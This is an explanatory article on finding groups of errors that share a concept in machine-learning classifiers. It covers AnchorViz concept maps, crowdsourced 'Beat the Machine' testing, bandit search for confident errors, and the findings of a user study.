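# Finding groups of model errors by exploring a dataset through concepts

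## Errors that share a concept, and why ordinary sampling misses them

In concept-based error discovery, a person tests a machine-learning model by picking a concept that some of the data share, such as "restaurant menu" or "stop sign under snow". They gather the items that fit the concept and check whether the model fails on them far more often than on the rest of the data. People do this because a model with good average performance can still be nearly useless on some recognisable kind of input, and neither the average nor the model's confidence necessarily reveals the problem.

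The simplest model to test in this way is a binary classifier, which sorts items (web pages, images, conversations) into a positive and a negative class. It gives each item a score, usually between 0 and 1, and predicts the positive class if the score is above a threshold. For example, a recipe classifier with a threshold of 0.5 labels a page that scores 0.93 as a recipe, but not a page that scores 0.08. Scores further from the threshold indicate more confident predictions.

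In *AnchorViz*, a 2018 paper on an interactive map of a dataset, Chen, Suh and colleagues imagine a food blogger who builds such a classifier. The blogger has already marked restaurant menus as negative, but the classifier still labels some menu-like pages as recipes, and these turn out to be the pages of catering firms. "Catering page" is a concept, a meaning that a person can name and that some items share. A failure group is a set of items that share a concept and on which the model errs much more often than on average. Papers also call it a slice, blind spot or bug. Scattered errors share no concept, so finding one does little to help the blogger find the next.

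Suppose the dataset holds 10,000 pages, 200 of them from caterers. The classifier gets 60% of the catering pages wrong (120 errors) and 3% of the other 9,800 (294 errors), for an overall error rate of 4.1%. If it got only 3% of the catering pages wrong, the overall rate would be 3.0%. Its failure on most catering pages therefore raises the overall rate by only about one percentage point. Reading a random sample doesn't help much either. Someone who checks 100 pages will find about four errors, and on average only one of them will be on a catering page, which is easy to mistake for chance.

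Language models from 2026 also make errors that share a concept. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested several models on multiple-choice questions about invented workplace vocabularies and withheld the definitions. GPT-6-astra answered 36.5% of the questions wrongly when a common word had a new local meaning, against 4.2% when words kept their usual meaning. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the figures were 44.2% and 14.8%. A single concept, common words with new local meanings, separates the questions with higher error rates from the rest. Wu and Xiao designed the questions to expose this weakness, so the rates do not carry over to everyday use.

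### Measuring how alike two items are

To gather items that share a concept, software needs a number for how alike two items are. One simple method counts words. Take a vocabulary of three words: menu, order and flour. A restaurant's page uses them 3, 1 and 0 times, a catering page 2, 2 and 0 times, and a recipe 0, 1 and 3 times. Each page is now a list of three numbers, a vector, and cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors:

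$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

For the catering page and the restaurant page, the top of the fraction is 2×3 + 2×1 + 0×0 = 8. The lengths of the two vectors are √8 and √10, so the similarity is 8/8.94, or 0.89. For the catering page and the recipe, the top is 2 and the similarity is 0.22. Doubling every count on a page doesn't change its similarity to other pages, so a long page and a short one on the same subject still match.

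Word counts miss the similarity between two pages that express the same thing in different words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item so that similar items have similar lists. A word-count vector is a crude embedding, and a neural network can learn a better one, in which "caterer" and "banquet service" lie close together. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and text so that both share one embedding space, with high cosine similarity for true pairs and low similarity for mismatched ones. A typed phrase can therefore retrieve pictures. In an example from *Generative Models* (2026), the words "a photo of a cat" lie close to a real photograph of a cat.

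### Confident errors and their causes

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) divides errors by the model's confidence. A known unknown is an error made with low confidence, so its score already marks it as doubtful. An unknown unknown is an error made with high confidence, so nothing flags it.

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) show how such an error can arise. In their imagined training set, every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. Colour alone separates the two classes perfectly, so a model may learn to use colour and ignore whiskers and nose shape. It will then label white dogs as cats with high confidence, which makes white dogs a failure group.

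Wu and Xiao checked whether a current language model's confidence gives any better warning of errors. They asked DeepSeek V4 Flash each question ten more times and also recorded its stated confidence. Of the 229 questions the model had first answered wrongly, it gave the same wrong answer all ten times on 93. A signal can be scored by how often a random wrong answer looks more doubtful than a random right one, with 0.5 being chance. On the redefined common words, disagreement among the ten answers scored 0.56 and stated confidence scored 0.46.

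A second way to sort errors is by cause. Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, proved that four types cover every case. In the vocabulary that Chen and colleagues use, the causes are these:

- Mislabelling: somebody gave a training item the wrong label, and the model reproduces it.
- Learner error: the features and the data would allow a correct classifier, but the learning algorithm does not return it, for instance because a penalty on large weights pulls it away.
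- Ignorance: the model has the features it needs but has not had the right example. Meek's own name for this is a boundary error.
- Feature blindness: the model has no feature that tells the item apart from items of the other class. Meek files this under representation errors, together with cases where the features suffice but the family of classifiers is too simple to use them.

Meek's definitions can be tested by adding the misclassified item to the training data with its correct label and retraining. If the new classifier gets every item in the enlarged training set right, the error was ignorance. If a mistake remains, the cause may be a learner error, but one can rule that out by using an algorithm that always finds a perfect fit when one exists. Meek proves that plain logistic regression, which weights and adds up features, is such an algorithm. The cause must then be a missing feature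 or a wrong label somewhere in the training set, and a person has to look at the items to determine which, because software cannot.

The three-word vocabulary shows why more labels do not fix feature blindness. Suppose a catering page and a recipe both use menu, order and flour 0, 1 and 3 times. A classifier that uses only those counts must give both pages the same score, so it gets one of them wrong at any threshold. More catering labels can only change which page it gets wrong. Fixing the error requires a new feature, and someone has to notice the concept before they can write one. In *AnchorViz*, a longer article on the same tool, Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues (2019) add that this matters most when a person builds a model by adding features one at a time. A network that learns its own features may pick up the missing one from new examples, so the distinction between ignorance and feature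 blindness is less sharp for such models.

A model's confidence in an error is separate from the error's cause. The white dog is an unknown unknown, and its cause is plausibly what Meek calls ignorance, since the features already included the whiskers and the nose.

### Where the usual samples look

Labeling takes time and money, so people who test or train a classifier have to choose which items to check. Uncertainty sampling picks the items whose scores are nearest the threshold. This is a sensible way to refine a boundary that is already roughly in the right place, but it is close to the worst way to find confident errors. If the 120 misclassified catering pages all score above 0.9, and the budget covers the 300 pages nearest to 0.5, the sample may well cover only scores from 0.4 to 0.6 and contain none of them. After retraining, the next round again picks the items nearest the threshold,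 so it includes the catering pages only if their scores have moved close to it.

Uniform random sampling has no such bias, but it is slow when the important class is rare. Attenberg and colleagues estimate that under 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. With a classifier that is right 95% of the time on each class, a person would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier had labeled harmless, and would also see about 1,000 false alarms.

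### Paying people to fool the model

Attenberg and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to submit web addresses that a classifier would get wrong. They did this for two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content.

The design took several attempts. At first, workers earned one cent per five addresses, plus up to 50 cents for each one that the classifier got wrong, and trusted human judges decided the true class. The judges took minutes or hours, so workers could not tell whether they were doing well. The next version showed the classifier's verdict immediately. Workers then looked for the easiest errors, which were harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hateful. The dangerous errors were hateful pages that it let through. Some workers also submitted random addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers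 then made each direction of error a separate task. Finally, they tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, so that an error at nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents and one at 75% earned less.

The baseline was a stratified random sample, which takes equal numbers of pages from each band of the score range and so finds more errors than a uniform one. For hate speech, reviewers found errors in 9% of the sampled pages, while 27% of the workers' submissions were errors. For adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. A quarter of the errors workers found were pages the classifier had passed as benign with 100% confidence, whereas most errors in the stratified sample lay close to the threshold. The comparison somewhat overstates the workers' success, because they saw the classifier's verdict before submitting a page, so their rate leaves out the pages they tried and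 dropped.

The errors the workers found also had patterns that a model could learn. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model to distinguish the two kinds of error among them, and it did fairly well on errors held back from training. It did poorly on the errors from the stratified sample, and a model trained on those did poorly on the errors the workers found, so the two methods were finding errors with different patterns. One reason, Ipeirotis said in an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, is that a model operates in the "closed world" of the data at hand, while people can think of cases that the data lack.

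### Searching partitions of the data

Lakkaraju and colleagues searched only within a dataset and asked the person only to supply the true label of each item an algorithm picked. They chose one critical class, where false positives are harmful, and kept only the items the model had assigned to that class with confidence above 0.65.

The algorithm first divides these items into partitions, each described by a short set of conditions on features, such as a review containing one word and lacking another. It favours partitions with brief descriptions and items that are similar in both features and confidence, and it keeps adding partitions until every item belongs to one. If the errors come from a gap in the training data, they should be concentrated in a few partitions.

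It then treats the partitions as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It draws once from each partition, and then at each step $t$ draws from the partition $i$ with the largest value of $\bar{u}_t(i) + b_t(i)$. The first term is the average reward from that partition so far, where an unknown unknown earns 1 and a small penalty is subtracted for each label. The second is a bonus for partitions with few draws, which keeps the search from settling on one partition too early. Since every draw removes an item from its partition, the average gives older results less weight.

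The researchers tested the algorithm on two sets of film-related sentences, Amazon reviews, and 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, letting it request labels for a fifth of the candidates. For the photographs, they trained a decision tree on only black dogs and non-black cats. One of the resulting partitions held white chihuahuas, another brown dogs, and a third white cats. The algorithm drew less often from the white cats, which contained few errors. It collected more reward than choosing candidates at random or taking the least confident ones first. Across all four datasets, the errors were also more concentrated than in random partitions of the same sizes, with entropy (a measure of spread) about 32–37% lower. In three of the four, however, the researchers had created the errors themselves by removing subgroups from the training data, which made the errors cluster, so naturally occurring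 errors may be less concentrated.

Counting errors as the reward has a side effect. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, found that the bandit, once it had located a rich partition, went on returning near-copies. On photographs, most of its first five finds were striped cats near a cage. They proposed to score a search by how much of the data its finds resemble:

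$$U = \sum_{x} c(x)\,\max_{q}\,\mathrm{sim}(x,q)$$

Here $c(x)$ is the model's confidence on item $x$, and $q$ runs over the errors found so far, so a second striped cat adds almost nothing. On their own reconstructions of the four datasets, the bandit did worse by this measure than querying the least confident candidates, and their greedy search beat the bandit by 24% to 46%. They acknowledge that the bandit was built for a different goal, but someone who wants to know what kinds of failure a model has needs variety more than a high count.

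Chen and colleagues raise another objection to each design. Beat the Machine doesn't record the concepts people used. A worker might think to look for hatred towards dwarfs (a real case, according to Attenberg and colleagues) and submit five good addresses, but the system stores only the addresses. The next worker has to think of the idea again, and rare cases are hard to recall. A later crowdsourcing design, *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, gives workers a readable rule that approximates the model's confident predictions and challenges them to contradict it. The rule gives workers a starting point, but it describes the model rather than what they know about the subject.

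The guided search depends on the features it receives. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that if the features cannot characterise the errors, no algorithm will do better than blind search. If catering pages and recipes have the same word counts, for example, no partition based on those counts can separate them, and a person who could tell them apart at a glance cannot add that distinction to the search.

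## How a concept map of a dataset is built and read

AnchorViz lets a person add such distinctions while searching. Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington presented the tool in 2018 and extended it in 2019. The tool draws each item in a dataset as a mark inside a circle. The user places concepts, called anchors, on the rim, and every item moves towards the anchors it resembles. The colour and shape of each mark show what the classifier predicts and whether somebody has labeled the item, so an unexpected prediction stands out from its neighbours.

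To make an anchor, the user drags an item onto the rim. Dropping more items on the anchor adds them to its definition. Clicking the anchor opens a panel where the user can name it, look through its items and remove any that no longer fit. The user can store an anchor in a drawer below the map and bring it back later.

The user does not need to know the missing concept in advance. An anchor for a familiar concept, such as restaurant menus, gathers similar items around it. An odd prediction among those items can lead the user to an unfamiliar concept.

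The layout builds on earlier methods. *Visualization of a Document Collection with Implicit and Explicit Links* (Olsen, Korfhage and colleagues, 1993) described VIBE, which places documents between points that stand for keywords or sample documents. *Dust & Magnet* (Yi, Melton and colleagues, 2005) turned the columns of a data table into magnets that attract the rows. AnchorViz's position formula comes from a method called RadViz. Chen and colleagues have the user supply the anchors instead of using a model's existing features as magnets, because those features may be unrelated to the items the model gets wrong.

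### From similarities to a position

For each item and each anchor, the software computes a similarity. If the anchor consists of example pages, this is the cosine similarity of word counts from the previous section. The item then goes to the average of the anchor positions, weighted by similarity:

$$p(i) = \frac{\sum_k s_k(i)\,v_k}{\sum_k s_k(i)}, \qquad v_k = (r\cos\theta_k,\; r\sin\theta_k)$$

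Here $s_k(i)$ is the similarity of item $i$ to anchor $k$, and $v_k$ is that anchor's position, at angle $\theta_k$ on a circle of radius $r$.

Suppose the radius is 1 and the anchors are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, which puts them at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An item's similarities to them are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1, so dividing by their sum changes nothing. The item's horizontal position is 0.6 − (0.5 × 0.3) − (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40, and its vertical position is 0.87 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.17. This places it on the side of the first anchor, which it resembles most.

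*Three-dimensional Radial Visualization of High-dimensional Datasets with Mixed Features* (Zhu, Dai and Maitra, 2019) explains the formula with springs. A spring connects the item to each anchor, and its stiffness is the item's similarity to that anchor. The item comes to rest at the point $p$ where the forces balance, so $\sum_k s_k(p - v_k) = 0$. Solving for $p$ gives the weighted average.

An item's share in an anchor is its similarity to that anchor divided by its total similarity to all anchors. When the user drags an anchor along the rim, an item with a share of 0.6 moves 60% as far in the same direction, and an item with no similarity to the anchor stays where it is. Users can therefore move an anchor back and forth to see which items it affects.

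A single anchor is not enough to rank items. Any item even faintly similar to it has a share of 1 and lands exactly on the anchor, while the rest stay at the centre. In their 2018 study, Chen and colleagues had people start with two anchors, one holding a positive item and the other a negative one.

### Different items on the same point

Dividing by the total similarity keeps every item inside the circle, but it also hides how strong the similarities are. As Zhu and colleagues point out, multiplying all of an item's values by the same number never moves it. An item with similarities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 has the same shares as the item in the example, so it also lands on (0.40, 0.17). A page that shares a single word with one anchor and nothing with the others lands on that anchor, as if it were a perfect match. Moving the anchors cannot separate a weak match from a strong one with the same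 shares. To tell them apart, the user has to open the items or add an anchor to which their similarities differ.

Opposite anchors cause a different ambiguity, because their pulls cancel. Suppose there are four anchors, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. An item sits at the centre if it resembles the anchors at 0 and 180 degrees equally, if it resembles the other two equally, or if it resembles none of them. Dragging an anchor does help here, since only the items with a share in it will move. With three separate anchors, each position corresponds to one set of shares, but with four or more, many sets can produce the same position. Zhu and colleagues note that more information is lost as the number of dimensions grows.

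The centre also gets crowded. In the 2019 study by Chen and colleagues, participants looked there for items that none of their anchors had captured, but the marks overlapped too much for participants to examine many of them. One suggestion was to show only the items that the anchors affect.

When a user puts one anchor on top of another, the formula adds an item's similarities to the two concepts. The stack therefore attracts items that match either concept, not just those that combine both, and it attracts them more strongly than one anchor would. One participant in the 2018 study tried to merge concepts this way. Suppose a user stacks an anchor for Turkish cuisine on one for desserts. A baklava recipe with similarities of 0.3 and 0.3 gets the same total pull as a kebab recipe with 0.6 and 0. If the two recipes are equally similar to all the other anchors, they land on the same point.

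Placing anchors close together can also make unrelated items appear close on the map. Zhu and colleagues show that, on a circle of radius 1, the squared distance between an item that resembles only anchor A and an item that resembles only anchor B is $2 - 2\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the anchors. The items are 2 apart when the angle is 180 degrees, 1.41 apart at 90 degrees, and only 0.52 apart at 30 degrees. Zhu and colleagues recommend spacing the anchors evenly and replacing the circle with a sphere, on which four anchors can all be equally far from one another. They add that, even in three dimensions, displaying many anchors doesn't help when the data have more than about ten dimensions.

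Even spacing suits a fixed set of columns better than concepts that a user arranges on purpose. Someone testing a recipe classifier may want menus and catering side by side, because both are negative. Chen and colleagues advise placing the anchors for concepts that the user wants to contrast at 90 degrees or on opposite sides. Opposite sides separate the concepts most, but items that resemble both then land in the crowded middle. *Discussion and Showcase of an Implementation of Task Taxonomies in Visualizations* (Böttger, Scheibel and Döllner, 2025) compared two versions of Dust & Magnet, a display of this family, and proposed changes to make them less misleading.

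### From restaurant menus to catering pages

The food blogger from the previous section already treats restaurant menus as negative. Suppose he drags a menu page to the left end of the rim, at (−1, 0), and a recipe to the right end, at (1, 0). Both pages have the word counts from the earlier three-word example. The tool also gives more weight to rare words, but this example uses only raw counts.

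The catering page from that example has a similarity of 0.89 to the menu and 0.22 to the recipe. Its shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so it sits at −0.6, well to the menu side. The classifier nevertheless labels it as a recipe, and its colour differs from that of the menus around it. The blogger opens it, sees that it belongs to a caterer, a concept he had not thought of, and labels the page negative.

He then drags the page to the rim to make a catering anchor, at 120 degrees, on the same side as the menus. This helps him find other catering pages that the menu anchor attracted less strongly. Suppose one of these pages uses the words menu, order and flour 1, 2 and 0 times. With only the menu and recipe anchors, it sat at −0.43, closer to the middle. Adding the catering anchor moves it to (−0.46, 0.42), between catering and menus. If the classifier labels this page as a recipe too, the blogger has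 evidence of a failure group. He then writes a feature for catering and retrains the model. If the feature fixes the problem, the marks near the catering anchor will change to the negative colour.

The map can reveal a concept that the classifier lacks because the two use different information. The classifier in the 2018 study used a small set of features written by hand, while the map compared pages by their words. Two pages with the same count of each word would still appear at the same point on the map, but a person can read both.

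### When an item counts as contrasted

A user can scan the map for predictions that clash with nearby anchors. To measure how well a set of anchors brings out errors, Chen and colleagues also wrote an exact rule for such items, which they call contrasted items:

1. Find the anchors that lie within half the circle's radius of the item, and keep at most the three nearest.
2. Give each of these anchors the true class of most of its example items.
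3. Take the majority class among these anchors. If there is a tie, the class stays undecided.
4. If the classifier predicts the opposite class for the item, the item is contrasted.

With only the menu and recipe anchors, the blogger's first catering page is 0.4 from the menu anchor and has no other anchor within 0.5. Menus are negative and the classifier predicts positive for this page, so it is contrasted. The second catering page is 0.57 from the menu anchor and has no anchor within 0.5, so it is not contrasted. Once the catering anchor is at 120 degrees, the second page is 0.44 from that anchor and becomes contrasted.

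The limit of half the radius is fairly strict. When two anchors are opposite each other on the circle, an item needs at least three quarters of its total similarity to be with one anchor to count as that anchor's neighbour. The item at (0.40, 0.17) has 0.6 of its total similarity with its nearest anchor but is 0.62 away from it, so it has no neighbouring anchors and cannot be contrasted.

The result also depends on where the user puts the anchors. If the blogger places the catering anchor at the top of the circle, at 90 degrees, the second catering page ends up 0.56 from it and is no longer contrasted, even though the pages and the classifier haven't changed. Someone who wants a list of suspicious items should try several layouts.

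A contrasted item isn't necessarily an error. A correctly classified recipe could use many of the words found on menus, or an unrelated page could appear beside an anchor because of a faint similarity to it. The rule also relies on an anchor's examples having known classes. An anchor made from a list of words has no examples, so the user has to decide which class to expect near it.

Users can also find suspicious items without giving the anchors a class. They look for a mark whose colour differs from those around it, such as one positive prediction in an area of negative ones.

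### Reviewing groups of similar items

Several thousand pages would fill the circle with overlapping marks, so the 2018 version groups similar pages in advance. It uses hierarchical clustering. Each page starts as a group of its own, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one group holds everything. The distance between two groups, $A$ and $B$, is the average distance over all pairs with one page from each:

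$$d(A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B} d(a,b)$$

Here, the distance between two pages is 1 minus their cosine similarity. The blogger's two catering pages are 0.05 apart, so they merge first. The menu page is 0.11 from one and 0.29 from the other, an average of 0.20, so it joins them next. The recipe joins last, at an average distance of 0.80.

This produces a tree in which every group splits into two. Going through it one split at a time would take many clicks, so the software reorganises the tree. Starting at the top, it opens groups level by level so that each view holds up to 500 marks, each representing a single page or a group. Chen and colleagues considered 500 "neither too cluttered nor sparse" and left finding the best number to later work.

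Each group appears as a square whose size depends on the number of items in it. Coloured areas inside the square show how many items have positive or negative labels and how many have positive or negative predictions. A square with negative labels and positive predictions suggests an error in the labels, the classifier or the grouping. Clicking on a square opens the group, and a trail beside the map lets the user return to earlier views.

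The groups move with the anchors, but their members stay the same because the clustering uses only the words on the pages. This lets a user judge many similar pages together. If a group contains 40 near-identical pages from one recipe site and the classifier rejects all of them, the user can find the problem by looking at a few.

Groups can also hide rare failures. If one catering page falls into a group with 39 menus, its positive prediction takes up only a fortieth of the square. The square's position comes from the average similarities of all 40 pages, so the catering page barely affects that either.

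For the 2019 study, in which people built a classifier from scratch, Chen and colleagues replaced the groups with a sample. A pilot participant had found the groups "more confusing than helpful", and the researchers suspected that the groups were less useful because an early classifier's predictions are unreliable. The new version shows up to 50 positive and 50 negative predictions, chosen for being closest to the decision threshold, and selects them again each time the classifier retrains.

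This makes the map much easier to read but brings back the main weakness of uncertainty sampling, because a confident error will not appear if 50 other predictions of the same class are closer to the threshold. The problem matters little at the very start, when the classifier is barely better than guessing and its confidence means little, but grows as the classifier improves. The 2019 version has a slider for filtering items by score, which would help if it filters before the sampling. If it filters afterwards, it can only remove some of the 100 items already on the map.

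### Anchors from examples and anchors from word lists

All anchors in the 2018 version consist of examples. The 2019 article added anchors made from word lists, which Chen and colleagues call dictionaries. To make one, the user clicks on the rim, names the concept and types in its words. A firearms anchor might list pistols, rifles, shotguns and machine guns. The anchor's score for an item is the number of times the listed words occur in it.

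Examples are useful when a person can recognise a concept but would struggle to describe it. Several participants in the first study found foreign-language pages in the dataset. Using a French page as an anchor, they could separate other French pages from the rest, because French pages share many common words. In the second study, which had only word lists, participants who came across foreign-language items had no good way to deal with them.

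The drawback is that the user has to come across a suitable example first. One participant wanted a keyword search to look for difficult items he already had in mind. An example also tends to contain several concepts. A blog post with a recipe for a Turkish dessert might attract Turkish recipes, desserts or other blog posts, and the user does not choose which. Participants who were less familiar with word-count similarity struggled to understand why some items were near certain anchors.

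Adding more examples may not solve this. One participant thought that it made an anchor stronger, but it may have made the concept broader instead. Suppose the blogger adds the first catering page to his menu anchor, and the software adds up the word counts of the two pages. The anchor's similarity to that catering page rises from 0.89 to 0.97, but its similarity to the recipe also rises, from 0.10 to 0.16, and its similarity to the original menu page falls from 1.00 to 0.98.

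A word list is easier to understand, since the user wrote it and can see which words an item matched. The list can also serve as a feature of the classifier, which is the kind of repair that feature blindness requires. For example, after finding the catering pages, the blogger could write a list with words such as "catering" and "banquet", use it as an anchor to see which pages it attracts, and then switch it on as a feature.

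Word lists mislead when words have several meanings. Chen and colleagues describe a student who wants to find online posts about guns and creates anchors with words such as "shoot", "pistol" and "rifle". Some of the posts that move towards these anchors are about photography, where people also talk about shooting and shots. She learns from this mistake that the dataset contains photography posts. She then creates a photography anchor to separate these posts from the gun posts, labels the photography posts as negative and adds photography as a feature.

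A list also misses items that express the concept in words the user did not think of. The 2019 version does not match different forms of a word, so someone who lists "rifle" must also list "rifles". Some concepts are hard to reduce to words, such as that of a page that is mostly about an ingredient's health benefits but ends with a recipe.

Word counts can also give a false impression of strength. Chen and colleagues write that an item with five fruit words will be closer to a fruit anchor than an item with one. By their position formula, this is true only if other anchors also attract the items. If neither item contains words from any other list, both have a share of 1 in the fruit anchor and land on the same point. An advantage of the formula is that, like cosine similarity, it doesn't favor pages just because they are long.

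Chen and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that an anchor could use any function that scores items, including another trained model, such as one that measures sentiment. More recent tools for exploring text collections use examples and keywords in different ways. In *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces* (2026), the user groups a few example documents on a map, and a language model describes the meaning it infers from them and extends it to related documents. The description could make it clearer what the examples have in common, although it may not match what the user intended. In *KeySI* (2026), users define concepts mainly with keywords, because finding, reading and moving individual documents takes a lot of work. They can still open the documents to check which concept each one was placed under.

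## What people found with a concept map in observed sessions

In a 2018 test of AnchorViz, Chen and colleagues watched 16 people look for the errors of a classifier that recognises web pages about home cooking. They had planned a controlled comparison with uncertainty sampling, but dropped it because the first four of their 20 recruits took too long to learn the tool and the task. They treated those four sessions as a pilot and used the other 16 to observe how people search.

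All the participants worked at one large software company, nine of them as applied data scientists. Four had only taken some machine learning courses, and five had doctorates in related fields. After an introduction and a practice round on travel pages, each participant spent 20 minutes on the cooking classifier, sharing their screen and thinking aloud. Their task was to find and label a varied set of pages where they disagreed with the classifier.

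### A classifier with deliberate gaps

The pages came from the Open Directory Project, a web directory that volunteers had sorted into categories. The researchers built a logistic regression classifier with 37 features, each a word list that a person had written. They then deleted 25 features related to cooking, such as appliances and seasoning, and cut each of the remaining 12 to a single word or phrase. Finally, they removed the training pages that the weakened classifier got wrong. The classifier was 100% accurate on the 309 labeled pages that remained and 75.8% accurate on separate test pages.

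A developer can easily end up in this position, with no errors left in the training data and no idea where the others are. During the sessions, participants could label pages but could not add features or retrain the model, so they all worked with the same predictions throughout.

The classifier also got 943 of the map's 3,691 unlabeled pages wrong (25.5%). To see which errors came from feature blindness, where the model lacks a feature for the missing concept, the researchers added the misclassified pages to the training data one at a time and retrained the classifier each time. It still got 886 of them wrong (94% of the errors and 24.0% of all unlabeled pages).

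The figure of 886 is an estimate. Chen and colleagues don't say whether their logistic regression penalised large weights. If it did, some of the 886 may be learner errors. With a penalty, one added page shifts the scores only a little, which may be enough to correct a page that scores 0.48 but not one that scores 0.05, so confident errors would look like feature blindness more often. Meek suggests retraining with different penalty strengths to detect this. The test can also miss cases, because retraining may correct the added page but misclassify another. Still, the researchers had deleted two thirds of the features, so missing features probably explain most of the errors.

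### How many errors participants found

Participants found 40.9 errors on average, or about one every 30 seconds, though the number varied widely (standard deviation 19.6). For 15 of the 16 participants, errors made up a larger share of what they found than of the pages chosen by random, stratified random or uncertainty sampling. The same was true of feature blindness errors. Errors made up 24% of what the remaining participant found, slightly less than their share of the data.

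Of the first 50 or so pages that uncertainty sampling picked, 47.8% were errors, nearly twice the rate in the data. But only 8.7% were feature blindness errors, the kind that reveal a missing concept, compared with 24.0% of all unlabeled pages. Picking at random would be expected to find almost three times as many of these errors, although the 8.7% amounts to only about four pages. Chen and colleagues had expected the low rate, since uncertainty sampling picks pages near the threshold, which the existing features leave ambiguous.

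The comparison favours the participants. The instructions asked them to label pages on which they disagreed with the classifier, so they could open a page, see that the prediction was right, and move on without labelling it. Every page that a sampler picks counts, whether or not the classifier got it right. Beat the Machine had the same problem. The number of pages a participant opened per error found would be a fairer measure.

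Participants also found many of the same pages. The 16 participants found an average of 40.9 errors each, or about 654 in total, but together they found only 493 different pages, some of which were not errors. At least 160 of the finds were therefore repeats, possibly because everyone began with the same two anchors.

### Anchor error precision and recall

To judge the anchors separately from the person's reading of the pages, Chen and colleagues used contrasted items, those whose predicted class is the opposite of the class of the anchors nearest to them. They defined two measures:

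$$\text{AEP} = \frac{\text{errors among contrasted items}}{\text{contrasted items}}, \qquad \text{AER} = \frac{\text{errors among contrasted items}}{\text{all errors}}$$

Anchor error precision (AEP) is the chance that a contrasted item is an error. Anchor error recall (AER) is the share of all errors that are contrasted items in the layout.

Suppose a map shows 200 pages, 50 of them errors, and the anchors produce 16 contrasted items, 7 of them errors. Precision is 7/16, or 44%, and recall is 7/50, or 14%. After the user moves an anchor, the map has 40 contrasted items, 12 of them errors. Recall rises to 24%, but precision falls to 30%, not far above the 25% expected from picking pages at random.

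The researchers calculated both measures each time a participant created or changed an anchor, opened a group, or viewed or labeled a page, and averaged them for each person. They used the position of every page, including those hidden inside groups at the time. The measures therefore describe what a layout could reveal, which may be more than the participant saw.

Average precision was above the 25.5% base rate for 12 of the 16 participants. If the anchors were useless and each participant had an even chance of beating the base rate, 12 or more would do so about 4% of the time. But this calculation treats the participants as independent, and they shared a dataset and their first two anchors.

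The base rate may also be too easy to beat. Deleting cooking features makes a classifier miss cooking pages, so its errors are probably mostly among its negative predictions. In the extreme case where all 943 errors were missed cooking pages, about 2,800 of the unlabeled pages would have negative predictions, and 34% of those would be errors. Every contrasted item near a positive anchor has a negative prediction, so in that case a positive anchor that attracted pages at random could reach 34% precision without capturing any concept. Comparing contrasted items with other pages that have the same prediction would remove this advantage.

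Recall averaged 13%, so a typical layout singled out about 125 of the 943 errors. Chen and colleagues reply that the tool is meant to find critical errors, and that contrasted items included feature blindness errors more often than the samplers' picks did. The 13% is also for a single layout, and a participant can cover more errors by continuing to move the anchors.

In their 2019 article on the same tool, Suh and colleagues add that both measures depend on the classifier as well as the anchors. One participant concluded that the classifier was "doing nice for sushi". A clear sushi anchor could reveal no errors because there would be few to find, but the user would still learn from it that sushi is not a failure group.

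### Random pages usually improved the classifier more

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the pages participants found made good training data. They restored all 37 features, added each participant's pages to the training set, retrained, and measured accuracy on 1,600 test pages. For comparison, they did the same with the first 50 pages from each sampler.

Every participant found pages that improved the classifier more than uncertainty sampling did. But only three of the 16 participants found pages that produced a more accurate classifier than random sampling did. For the other 13, labeling 50 random pages would have worked at least as well, and they wouldn't have had to learn the map or search for pages.

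Chen and colleagues explain this by noting that most pages in the dataset had scores far from the threshold, so random samples also picked up confident errors. This explains why random sampling beat uncertainty sampling, but not why it beat people. At the base rate, 50 random pages contain about 13 errors, roughly 12 of them from feature blindness. Participants supplied three times as many errors on average, but usually improved accuracy less.

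The balance of the added pages may be part of the reason. Unlike a collection of errors, a random sample resembles the test set, with about half its pages on cooking and most of its pages easy. If most of a participant's finds were cooking pages the classifier had missed, adding them could lead it to label too many pages as cooking. Some finds may also have been near-copies of each other, such as pages from the same recipe site, which would add little new information. The samplers also always supplied 50 pages, while some participants found far fewer.

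The researchers' other objections, which concern the test itself, are stronger. Some participants found insect recipes, but the test set contained none, so learning about them could not raise the measured accuracy. Any rare concept has this problem. If a concept covers one page in a thousand, fixing every error on those pages raises accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Restoring the features matters even more, because a feature blindness error is mainly useful for showing a person which feature to write. In this test, every classifier was given the missing features, including those trained on random pages, so the test measured only the value of the labels. On that question, the result is clearly unfavourable to the map. The study could not show whether the map's users would have written better features than people reading random pages, because nobody wrote any features.

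The three who beat random sampling were all among the eight most experienced participants, who either built models frequently or had a doctorate in the field. This would happen one time in ten if experience made no difference, so it is only weak evidence that experience helped. The participant with the lowest error rate was also among these eight. According to the 2019 article, participants who interacted with more contrasted items improved test accuracy more. Contrasted items may be useful, or more capable participants may have both used them more and chosen better pages.

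### How participants searched

Everyone looked for marks that stood out by colour or position, such as a page labelled positive among negative predictions, or one far from the cluster in the middle. Most put anchors for cooking concepts on one side of the circle and anchors for other concepts on the other. They spent most of their time checking pages that were near an anchor but had predictions that didn't fit its concept.

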